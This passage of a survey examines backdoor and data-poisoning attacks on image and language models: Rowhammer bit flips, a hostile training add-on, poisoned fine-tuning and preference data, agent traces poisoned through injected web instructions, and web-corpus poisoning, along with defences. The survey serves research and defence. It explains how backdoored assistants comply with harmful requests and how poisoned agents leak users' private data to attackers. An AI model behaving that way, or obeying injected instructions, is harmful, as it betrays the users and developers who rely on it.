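On real hardware, hammering also flips bits that the attacker didn't want to change. Roy and colleagues first map which cells flip in a particular memory module, then choose where to place each part of the model so that the wanted and unwanted flips together produce the backdoor. On three modules of DDR4, a common type of computer memory, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 reached attack success rates of about 90% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed above 83%, down from between 90% and 94%. When the team tested an earlier method designed around a single flip, unwanted flips on one module reduced VGG-16's accuracy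 to 52.5%.

The 90% success rate should be compared with a baseline, for the reason Shen and colleagues gave. These attackers compute a trigger that pushes the model towards the target class, so the trigger partly works without a backdoor. An unmodified ResNet-20 misclassified 62% of triggered images in its 8-bit version and 49% in its 32-bit version. With the bit flips, the attack success rates on the same module were 95% and 90%, so the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points.

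The attack that Roy and colleagues describe needs all of the following:

- the right to run a program, without special privileges, on the same physical machine as the victim's model
- the model's exact weights, which is realistic if the victim uses a public model
- memory that is vulnerable, and time to map it beforehand
- influence over where the operating system places the model in memory
- a model that stays loaded for a long time on the same hardware

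### Bit flips in language models

Roy and colleagues left language models to future work. Other researchers have changed the behaviour of language models with bit flips, but the experiments below either had no trigger or took place in simulation.

Coalson and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of a real graphics card (GPU), which weakened the safety training of five open language models. The change affected all inputs, so it was not a backdoor. Their attack requires that the attacker and the victim take turns on one GPU, that the victim's data stays in its memory between turns, and that the operator has switched off error correction. The attacker runs programs with ordinary user rights and normally knows the model's weights, although some of the bit flips also worked on related models.

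The attack in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a backdoor. It uses bit flips chosen to make a model praise one soft-drink brand and disparage its rival. With 12 flips in Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, the sentiment of 84.6% of the tested answers shifted by more than a set threshold, compared with 12.8% without the attack. The figure was 71.8% for an attacked Mistral-7B and 62.8% for an attacked Qwen2.5-14B. Results on general tests hardly changed. Yan and colleagues describe the attack as trigger-free, but the bias appears only when the topic comes up, much like the subject triggers that Fendley and colleagues call identity triggers. Yan and colleagues report no flips on physical memory, so their experiment identifies which bits would matter but doesn't show that an attacker could reach them.

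The number of bits an attacker can flip depends on the hardware and has risen fast. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It produced up to eight flips across four memory banks, and these ruined models' accuracy. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off, but none on the newer cards tested or on cards with HBM, the memory in NVIDIA's large data-centre GPUs. *TFL* (2026) describes similar progress on DDR5, the successor to DDR4 in ordinary computer memory. One team succeeded on only one of ten modules, and a later team then got reliable flips.

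### Compromising the training code

An attacker who controls the training code can plant a backdoor while the victim trains an otherwise clean model. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies the add-on packages that speed up training. No training framework can support every make of chip by itself, so frameworks let outside code plug in and, for speed, let it work directly on the model's numbers.

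The team built a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, an engine for training and running models. An accomplice outside the victim's systems gets a poisoned image with a faint hidden mark into the training data. When the add-on detects the mark, it repeats the image in many later batches and increases its effect on the model's weights. A 0.02% poison rate then has the effect of a 20% rate.

With the add-on, poisoning a single image gave an attack success rate above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the image classifier ResNet-18. Without it, two standard attacks reached only 0.9% and 10.1% on CIFAR-10, even with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The add-on is working software and the models were actually trained with it, but the researchers attacked only their own training runs.

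Rahaman and colleagues used language models only for a different attack, which leaks a developer's training settings. Their backdoor result may not carry over easily to language models, because the hidden mark in the backdoor attack is a slight change in pixel values, and tokens can't be changed slightly.

The add-on's author doesn't need administrator rights or advance knowledge of the victim's model and data. The other preconditions are:

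- The victim installs the add-on, perhaps because its name resembles that of a well-known package or because someone has hijacked a real one.
- The framework gives add-ons access to the gradients. ONNX Runtime gives the widest access in training, and PyTorch gives less.
- The partner shares a secret with the add-on's author and can get at least one example into the training data.

### Does an intruder need a backdoor?

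Many people doubt that backdoor and poisoning attacks matter. They argue that these attacks require control of the victim's machine, and that anyone with that control could steal data or change the model's output directly, either of which would work at least as well as a backdoor. If all of this is true, a backdoor gives little extra to an attacker who has already broken in.

The premise about control holds for an attacker who overwrites a weights file on a server. It also holds for *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), in which the attacker gains remote access to the victim's computer and then runs a program there to flip a bit of a language model. But it overstates the control needed for the memory attack by Roy and colleagues, which starts from an ordinary account on the same machine, and for a hostile add-on, which runs with the permissions of whoever installed it.

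On some hardware, however, an attacker who only shares a machine with the victim can take full control of it. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues started with an ordinary program on an NVIDIA A6000 and used bit flips to gain root access to the host computer, even with error correction switched on. Preparation took about four days, and the final stage took minutes. An attacker with root access can read the victim's files and replace the whole model, so there is little reason to alter the weights a few bits at a time.

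The attacker could also do something more direct with the add-on. Rahaman and colleagues accept that theirs could open network connections or start other programs, but they avoided this because security monitoring looks for that kind of activity.

Whether breaking into the victim's machine would serve the attacker as well as a backdoor depends on the goal. If the film distributor from the earlier example wants the review company's customer records, a backdoor won't help. If it wants good ratings for its films, an intruder on the company's server could edit the stored ratings, but would have to come back for each new batch of reviews. The intruder could instead add a line of code that returns "positive" whenever a review names one of the distributor's films. That line would keep working on new reviews, and writing it would require no knowledge of neural networks. However, any engineer who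 opened the file could see what the line does, whereas no one could find a backdoor by reading the model's weights.

People who consider the threat realistic therefore reply that some routes need only limited access, that a backdoor can outlast the intrusion, and that it is harder to notice. These arguments are stronger for some attacks than for others.

| Attack | Is limited access enough? | Does the backdoor outlast the intrusion? | Is it harder to notice than direct tampering? |
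|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting stored weights | No, it takes write access | Yes, until someone replaces the file | Yes, unless someone compares the file with a clean copy |
| Flipping bits in memory | Yes, but similar flips may give full control | No, it disappears when the model reloads | Yes, because the file on disk stays clean |
| Hostile training library | Yes | Yes, in every copy of the trained model | Yes, because there is no clean copy to compare |

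The objection is weakest against compromised training code. The add-on changes the weights that the developer saves, so the backdoor remains after the developer uninstalls the add-on. If the company sells its classifier to a hundred cinemas, every copy contains the backdoor, even though the attacker never broke into the cinemas' machines. Changing outputs on the training server would not affect those copies.

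The objection is mostly right for memory attacks. The backdoor lasts only as long as the model stays loaded, and an attacker who has lost access to the machine can't restore it. The backdoor may also be poorly hidden, since the 8-bit ResNet-20 lost about five percentage points of clean accuracy in tests by Roy and colleagues. A company that tested its running model would probably notice a loss of that size, but one that reloaded the model for the test would see nothing wrong.

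Whether overwriting a model file is worth the trouble depends on the target. An intruder on a company's server usually has better options. Qi and colleagues worry about a virus that writes the same slice of weights into every copy of a popular model on thousands of private devices, which could be worth the trouble.

The evidence on stealth comes from people who designed attacks, and some of it reflects the limits of current tools more than what detection could achieve. Malware scanners did not flag Rahaman and colleagues' add-on, but the public rules these scanners use don't yet cover this type of hostile code. A backdoor also requires somebody to deliver the trigger, which direct tampering does not.

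### Checking the weights

The simplest defence against an overwritten file is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The victim computes the hash when loading the model and compares it with a trusted value. That value should be stored away from the weights, because an intruder who can change the weights may also be able to change a hash stored beside them. Yan and colleagues note that cost and the limits of small devices hinder such checks.

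A check at load time can't catch bits flipped afterwards, so to find them the operator has to compute the fingerprint repeatedly from the copy in memory while the model is running. This is straightforward in principle, because ordinary use doesn't change the weights, but each check requires reading the whole model again. A cruder option is to reload the model regularly from a verified file, which removes the flips without detecting them. Neither measure helps against a hostile training library, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the developer computes the first fingerprint.

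### Error correction and isolation

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. On the workstation cards in *GPUThor*, it can correct one flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and detect two, which was enough to stop all earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so Coalson and colleagues assume that operators often leave it off. Customers can't always turn it on themselves. Lin and colleagues had no option to do so on three of their four cards, which they rented from a cloud provider. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction on the memory chip itself turn it on automatically.

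On the A6000, with error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair. In one other case, three bits flipped together, and the card changed the block to another wrong value without reporting an error. A detected error shuts down everything running on the card, so it would also end a backdoor attack on a model there. Undetected errors are the danger to a model's weights, and they were very rare.

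OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, relayed NVIDIA's advice that operators should not rely on error correction alone, but should also monitor memory errors, review which users share a GPU, and turn on the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. NVIDIA expects the IOMMU to block or greatly limit the takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues report that the three-bit error gave them root access even with the IOMMU on, so it seems to protect the host less than NVIDIA expects.

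Giving each customer a separate machine costs more, but it keeps other customers' programs off the victim's machine. It doesn't stop an attacker who gets a program onto that machine another way. Roy and colleagues propose keeping model weights out of the parts of memory where bits are known to flip. On one memory module, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91% and reduced the attack success rate to what the trigger achieves on an untouched model. Avoiding every vulnerable page would have ruled out between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory, depending on the module.

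### Pinned dependencies

Developers can protect training code by pinning their dependencies, which means fixing the exact version and fingerprint of every package they install. If an attacker later hijacks a package and publishes a hostile update, the pinned project keeps using the old version. Pinning doesn't help if the developer originally chose a hostile package or pinned a version that was already compromised. Rahaman and colleagues make a similar point about signed packages and reproducible builds, which confirm a package's origin but not its effect on the weights. A developer who suspects an add-on can retrain the model without it. The poisoned image would still be in the data, but a single image had almost no effect on its own.

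## How much fine-tuning data must an attacker control, and who can supply it?

An attacker who can't reach the victim's machine or training software may still be able to write some of the victim's fine-tuning examples. In the early experiments on BERT, the attacker wrote the whole training set. Later attacks worked with about a hundred examples, few enough for one contributor to supply. An attacker can now poison the training of some AI agents without submitting any data.

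### Attackers who write the whole dataset

In the main *BadNL* experiments, Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every clean example, so half of the final training set was poisoned. Only the dataset's publisher, or an insider who prepares it, could do that. Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest amount of poison that gave an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. They used a large version of BERT and SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. A fixed trigger needed poisoned examples equal to only 2% of the clean data, and reached an ASR of 100%. Triggers that disturb the text less needed 3% to 6%.

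A low poison rate can still require a lot of text. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model on about 4.6 million English-German sentence pairs. Three of their four trigger types reached an attack success rate above 90% once the poison rate passed 0.6%, or more than 27,000 pairs. A dataset publisher could add that many, but an ordinary contributor probably couldn't.

Cui and colleagues tested four dataset attacks on BERT at poison rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. One of their datasets, SST-2, has 6,920 film-review sentences for training, so these rates ranged from 69 poisoned sentences to nearly 1,400. At a given rate, inserting a fixed sentence usually worked best. The baseline, with no poisoned training data, was about 20%.

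The choice of trigger also affects how much data the attacker needs, because clean examples that contain the trigger teach the model to ignore it. Chen and colleagues tried two verb tenses as triggers, one rare and one common. On IMDB, where 44% of the reviews contained the common tense, switching from the rare tense to the common one lowered both ASR and clean accuracy by about 10%. On SST-5, where 5.3% of the texts contained the common tense, the switch lowered ASR by 0.5%. The film distributor from the earlier example faces this problem because its trigger is the title of its own film. Every honest review that pans the film weakens the backdoor, and the distributor can't remove those reviews from someone else's dataset.

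### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

Poisoning is dirty-label when the attacker gives the triggered text a wrong label, such as five stars on a scathing review, and clean-label when the label is correct. In tests by Cui and colleagues, clean-label attacks were less effective than dirty-label ones at the same poison rate.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, analyse a simple classifier that shows why. The classifier counts each word or phrase in a text, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score s. The probability that it assigns to "positive" is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Let x_T be the number of times the trigger appears and w_T its weight. For an example with the label "positive", the gradient of the loss L is

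∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ) = −x_T (1 − p).

Training shifts w_T in the opposite direction, so the trigger's weight rises in proportion to x_T (1 − p). If a review praises a film and the classifier already gives it p = 0.95, each appearance of the trigger contributes only 0.05. If the attacker takes a hostile review with p = 0.05 and labels it positive, each appearance contributes 0.95, or 19 times as much. A large language model is more complicated, but it also learns little about the trigger from examples it would have got right without it.

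The same equation suggests how to improve a clean-label attack. Wan and colleagues searched for truly positive texts that mentioned the trigger several times and that a model misclassified as negative. Many of the texts they found had been mislabelled, so they removed those by hand. The remaining texts were mostly lukewarm praise. They used a model they had trained themselves for the search, so they didn't need access to the victim's model.

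Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because a reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Dirty-label poisoning requires an attacker whose labels the victim accepts, such as a dataset publisher or a customer whose star rating becomes the label. A hired annotator can assign wrong labels but usually can't write the texts, so the trigger must already appear in them.

However, an unnatural trigger can still be detected when the poisoned examples are correctly labeled. Cui and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. Inserting odd words into SST-2 sentences raised perplexity by 413 on average, while inserting a natural sentence lowered it by 142.

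### From a whole dataset to a hundred examples

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers showed that much smaller contributions could be enough. The models they attacked are now old.

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 67,439 examples of film-review text. Adding 50 poisoned examples containing the trigger phrase, about 0.07% of the data, gave an ASR of 100% for each of three phrases. The victim could find these examples by searching for the phrase, so Wallace and colleagues also made examples that shared no tokens with it. Fifty of those gave an ASR of 49% when the phrase was a film title. Each ASR is based on 100 negative sentences. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%.

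To make the concealed examples, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

min over D_poison of L_adv(D_adv; arg min_θ L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ)).

The inner part is the victim's training on clean and poisoned data. The outer part measures the attacker's loss L_adv, which is low when the trained model misclassifies a set of texts D_adv that contain the trigger. Solving this exactly would require fully training a model for every candidate example. Wallace and colleagues instead simulated a single training step and replaced one token at a time, choosing replacements that should lower the attacker's loss after that step.

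The attack didn't need the victim's weights, because it averaged over several of the attacker's own models. But those models had the same architecture as the victim's, and the method mixed candidate sentences with batches of training data. Concealing the poison therefore makes discovery less likely but requires the attacker to know more. Some of the resulting sentences are also partly nonsense, so a person reading them might wonder where they came from.

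Controlling what a model writes was harder than flipping a label. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, and with 150 concealed poison examples, nearly 20% of its text about a particular phone was negative.

Ordinary users could supply such examples. Wallace and colleagues point out that companies often train on data that nobody inspects, such as messages people flag as spam. They cite earlier, cruder poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

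Wan and colleagues moved the attack to instruction tuning, in which a model learns many tasks at once from written instructions and examples. They trained versions of T5, a Google language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They used about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets and spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples over five of them. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, including detecting hate speech and insults, using negative texts that contained the trigger name. With dirty labels, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters classified nearly 100% of these texts as positive. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change.

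Wan and colleagues found that the backdoor spread to tasks the attacker never touched. Larger models were also easier to poison: with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as the smallest one. But 100 examples are about 2% of a training set of 5,000, which is not a tiny share. They report that correctly labelled poison also works, which matters because some attackers can't choose the labels. Anyone could submit tasks to the public collection they used, and OpenAI had trained on prompts from its customers. A customer who submits only a prompt doesn't control the answer that the company trains on, so a dirty-label attack, which relies on wrong answers, may not be possible.

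Chat assistants also learn from preference data. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the assistant then learns to give answers the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) describes an attack that poisons the comparisons to create a backdoor, which makes the assistant comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The assistant never learns from the comparisons directly, so the poison's effect has to survive two rounds of training.

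The attacker needs to put the trigger in the prompt and influence which answer is rated better. An annotator who writes prompts and also picks the better answers can do both, as can a user who rates replies in their own chats, if the company trains on those ratings. An annotator who only compares answers to other people's prompts would have to wait for a prompt that happens to contain the trigger.

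### Does the number of examples matter, or their share?

Most of these experiments used a single size of training set, so they couldn't show whether 100 poisoned examples would still work in a set a hundred times larger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set separately, in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

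For fine-tuning, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The training set contained harmless questions with answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. They increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and found that the ASR barely changed for a given number of poisoned examples. They also fitted a formula to the results, in which m is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

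ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m).

According to this formula, an ASR of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data would have produced a different formula, so it is less reliable for other experiments than for theirs.

In the same experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, run through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples than it did on Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works. For a simpler backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

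The backdoor was also hard to notice from the model's behavior. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It did worse than the original Llama on general tests, but better than a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. On easy science questions, for instance, the original scored 95%, the poisoned model 75% and the unpoisoned model 50%. A developer who saw a loss of general ability would therefore have no reason to blame poisoning.

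Even so, the number of poisoned examples needed depends considerably on the victim's training settings. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, increasing the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) sixteenfold reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. The order of the data also affected the attack, which worked best when the poisoned examples were spread randomly and mostly failed when they all came before the clean ones. An outside contributor controls neither the learning rate nor the order, but developers commonly shuffle their data, which helps the attacker.

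Further training can also weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, then trained them on German questions with English answers. The ASR fell below 30% after 100 of these question-answer pairs. The researchers knew what the backdoor did and trained against that behaviour. A company that doesn't know what to look for might still get some of this benefit from ordinary safety training, if the backdoor produces something that safety training already discourages.

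Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data, for example through outside contractors, is less well studied than that of poisoning pre-training data. A contractor seems able to supply enough poisoned examples, but any reader would recognise the harmful answers in them, even without knowing the trigger. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a company that reads 1,000 at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 100, though this check would not catch a clean-label attack.

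### Agents that learn from recorded actions

Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of what an agent saw at each step and what it did next, such as clicking on a web page or looking up a customer's order. Because collecting traces from people is slow and expensive, developers increasingly have a strong model (the teacher) perform the tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper model (the student) on the teacher's traces.

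In *Malice in Agentland* (2025, revised 2026), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues study three ways to poison this process. In each case, the attacker wants the agent to send the user's private information, or a description of the user's task, to the attacker's server when a trigger appears. The experiments use τ-Bench, which tests agents that serve shop and airline customers using software tools, and WebArena, which tests agents that carry out tasks on websites. The table gives the main results.

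| Threat model | What the attacker supplies | ASR on τ-Bench | ASR on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | Traces for the training set | 97.1% with 100 poisoned samples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
| Backdoored base model | A model that the developer then fine-tunes on clean data | Above 90% after fine-tuning | 100% after fine-tuning |
| Environment poisoning | A tool's output or a web page that the teacher reads | 100% with 200 poisoned samples (5%) | 91.65% with 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3%) |

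For direct poisoning on τ-Bench, the clean data was about 4,000 samples from shop tasks. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned samples, but its success rate jumped from 1% with 80 to 97% with 100. On WebArena, with about 45,000 samples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect.

The smallest model was the hardest to backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the τ-Bench data, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached an ASR of 47%, while versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion all exceeded 99%. The backdoor also carried over to airline tasks, which had no poisoned data, with an ASR of 82% in the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1% in the smallest.

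Triggers made of ordinary prose worked much better than strings of random-looking codes. In the web setting, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 98.2% for prose and 8.4% for codes of similar length. Prose also looks less suspicious on a web page, which helps the attacker.

Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned agents perform as well as agents trained on clean data. Their results mostly support this, but less firmly than their wording suggests. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the tasks before any fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poison. The gap between the last two figures could be due to chance, and either way the developer would see that fine-tuning had improved the agent.

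Direct poisoning requires the attacker to sell or publish traces, or to contribute to a shared collection. The attacker must also know which commands the agent can issue, because an invalid command in a trace would teach the agent nothing useful. Popular agent frameworks document these commands publicly, so they are easy to find.

In the second threat model, the attacker publishes a backdoored model. For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues planted the backdoor using training data that was 50% poisoned, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean samples. For WebArena, they used 25% poisoned data, then trained on a clean version of the same data. They also tested a defence that examines how fine-tuning changed the weights and flags unusual activity. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones.

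### Poisoning the websites instead of the dataset

Environment poisoning is the new part of the paper. The attacker doesn't touch the dataset, because when the attack starts the dataset doesn't exist. The developer's own teacher writes it while visiting websites and using tools. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker puts instructions for AI agents on a web page, perhaps in a part that human visitors can't see, or in the output of a tool.
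2. The teacher reads the instructions and obeys them, for example by sending its task description to the attacker's server.
3. The developer's software records what the teacher saw and what it did, and adds the trace to the training data.
4. The student learns from many such traces to obey the same instructions.

The second step is an ordinary prompt injection, which by itself would affect one session. Training makes the effect permanent and passes it on to a different model. On WebArena, the poisoned traces also had to get through two automatic stages before entering the dataset. One language model described the goal that the teacher's actions seemed to pursue, and another then discarded traces that didn't make sense for that goal.

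During testing, the trigger was the same injected text that the teacher had read, so the attack could have worked through prompt injection alone, without a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by showing the text to the student models before fine-tuning. The ASR was 17% on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.65% after fine-tuning. The poisoned training therefore made a large difference, although prompt injection alone would have produced a good part of the final ASR on WebArena.

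Many people have the access this attack needs, since anyone can put up a website. Wallace and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that people can get data into training sets by posting it online, so Boisvert and colleagues overstate the difference when they claim that all earlier work assumes direct access to the training pipeline. The new element in environment poisoning is that the attacker doesn't have to write a convincing training example, because the teacher produces one in the right format while doing a real task.

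It is less clear how often a teacher would come across the attacker's pages, because the researchers inserted the text into the environments themselves and controlled how much of the data it reached. To get 1,242 poisoned samples out of 54,000 from the open web, an attacker would need the teacher to visit the poisoned pages repeatedly. Boisvert and colleagues mention someone who controls a large pool of websites. A company whose tool the teacher uses regularly would be in a better position, and the τ-Bench experiment assumes such an attacker.

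All the student models learned by imitating traces. Many developers now add reinforcement learning afterwards, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this step, but they expect the backdoor to survive it, because an agent that leaks data and still finishes the task earns the full reward.

### Cleaning the data before training

Defenders who have the training data can look for poisoned examples before training the final model. Cui and colleagues propose a method called CUBE. The defender first trains a model on the whole suspicious dataset, even though this model may learn the backdoor, and uses it to turn each example into a vector. The vectors of poisoned examples tend to be close together and apart from the clean ones. CUBE clusters the vectors, keeps the largest cluster for each label and discards the rest. The defender then trains a new model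 on the remaining examples.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE with 10% of the data poisoned. The table shows attack success rates on SST-2. The last column gives the result of removing exactly the poisoned examples, which is the best any cleaning method could be expected to do.

| Type of trigger | No defence | CUBE | Perfect cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
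| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Older methods that look for suspicious words did little against the last two types. CUBE was not reliable on every dataset, though. On a dataset of toxic posts, the attack with inserted words still had an ASR of 100% after cleaning. On a large set of news articles, CUBE brought every ASR below 6%, but it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points with the structure and style triggers.

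CUBE doesn't need a trusted clean dataset, as some other defences do, but it assumes that the defender has the full training set with its labels, that the defender has enough compute to train twice, and that there are fewer poisoned examples than clean ones. A contributor who writes 1% of the data can't violate the last assumption, but a publisher can. In the main *BadNL* experiments on IMDB, which has two labels, the attacker added a poisoned copy of every review and gave all the copies the target label. If the original reviews were evenly split, that label would have two poisoned examples for every clean one, and CUBE would probably keep the poisoned examples and discard the clean ones.

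The method also needs a small set of labels to sort by, which chat examples and agent traces don't have. For instruction data, Wan and colleagues removed the examples with the highest loss, which eliminated many of the poisoned examples but also some useful data. Wallace and colleagues ranked training examples by perplexity, or by how close they were to the texts the model got wrong. Either ranking quickly found about half of the concealed examples, but finding 90% meant inspecting a large part of the dataset.

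Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, language models that flag unsafe content, on agent traces. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces, and the one that caught the most on τ-Bench also flagged 51.8% of the clean traces there. Sending data to a web address is normal for an agent, so a guardrail has to take the user's task into account to detect when it is malicious.

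One guardrail did much better against environment poisoning on WebArena, perhaps because the injected instructions remain in the trace. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. That would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough, since 225 samples had some effect in the direct attack. But 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and they did not train an agent on the filtered traces to test their conclusion.

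## Can an outsider get text into a pre-training corpus?

Fine-tuning data comes from a limited group of people, such as contractors, users and dataset publishers. Much of a pre-training corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can publish text. Three questions then depend on how developers build a corpus: whether a crawler will collect the text, whether a given developer will keep it after filtering, and whether the attacker can find out if any of this happened. People often assume the answer to all three is yes when they conclude that anyone can poison a large language model.

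### How developers build a web corpus

Many developers start building a pre-training corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It publishes a new crawl of roughly 2 billion items each month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The pages are collected by a crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. An outsider's page gets in only if the crawler finds it and the site doesn't block the crawler. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and doesn't run its scripts, so any text that a script would load is missing.

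Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles, and a stranger's edit enters the corpus if it is still in the article when Wikipedia takes the snapshot. Many image datasets are lists of links with captions. Each user downloads the images separately and gets whatever is at those addresses that day.

The developer then extracts the main text from each page and discards menus and other clutter, sometimes including readers' comments. Next, the developer filters the text, usually accepting or rejecting whole documents, so a stranger's comment usually passes or fails with the page around it. The filters check the language, apply rules about length, repetition and symbols, and often use a classifier to score quality. Some developers filter strictly. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a model for English and Indian languages whose developers sorted documents into low, medium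 and high quality and trained only on the high group.

Deduplication removes nearly identical documents, so if an outsider publishes one article on a thousand sites, most copies may disappear. The same comment posted under a thousand different articles is more likely to survive, because the pages as a whole differ. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a deduplication step made no difference to whether comments survived.

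Some developers also have a language model rewrite documents. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed nonsense strings and repeated instructions but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the false claims.

Finally, the developer mixes the sources, using only part of some and perhaps repeating others, and may leave out a document that passed every filter. In Dolma 3, an open corpus, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents and Wikipedia 0.067%.

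### Two weaknesses found in 2023

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so, and found two weaknesses in how people distributed large datasets.

Split-view poisoning, as Carlini and colleagues call it, affects datasets distributed as lists of links, because the content at an address can change after it is listed. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls the images that people later download from it. The researchers examined ten datasets, seven of captioned images and three of faces. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain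 hundreds of millions of images.

Shares this small can be enough for an attack to work. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought a few of the expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

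The second weakness, frontrunning, affects snapshots. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a bad edit stays in the snapshot if Wikipedia copies the article before the revert. An attacker could predict the time of copying well enough to make an edit shortly before it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

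For datasets distributed as lists of links, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each linked file, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. They added this check as an option to the most popular download tool, and six of the datasets adopted the hashes. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

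The paper suggests copying articles into snapshots in random order, or delaying a snapshot until trusted editors have reviewed recent changes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot process.

These findings now describe a small part of the problem for language models. Link lists matter mainly for models that learn from images. A text corpus such as FineWeb contains the text itself, so buying an expired domain can't alter text already in it. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words BERT learned from, but it makes up so little of Dolma 3 that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would affect about 0.004% of the corpus's documents. The link-list problem persisted in three datasets released after the first version of the paper. They also had no hashes, and expired domains held between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data.

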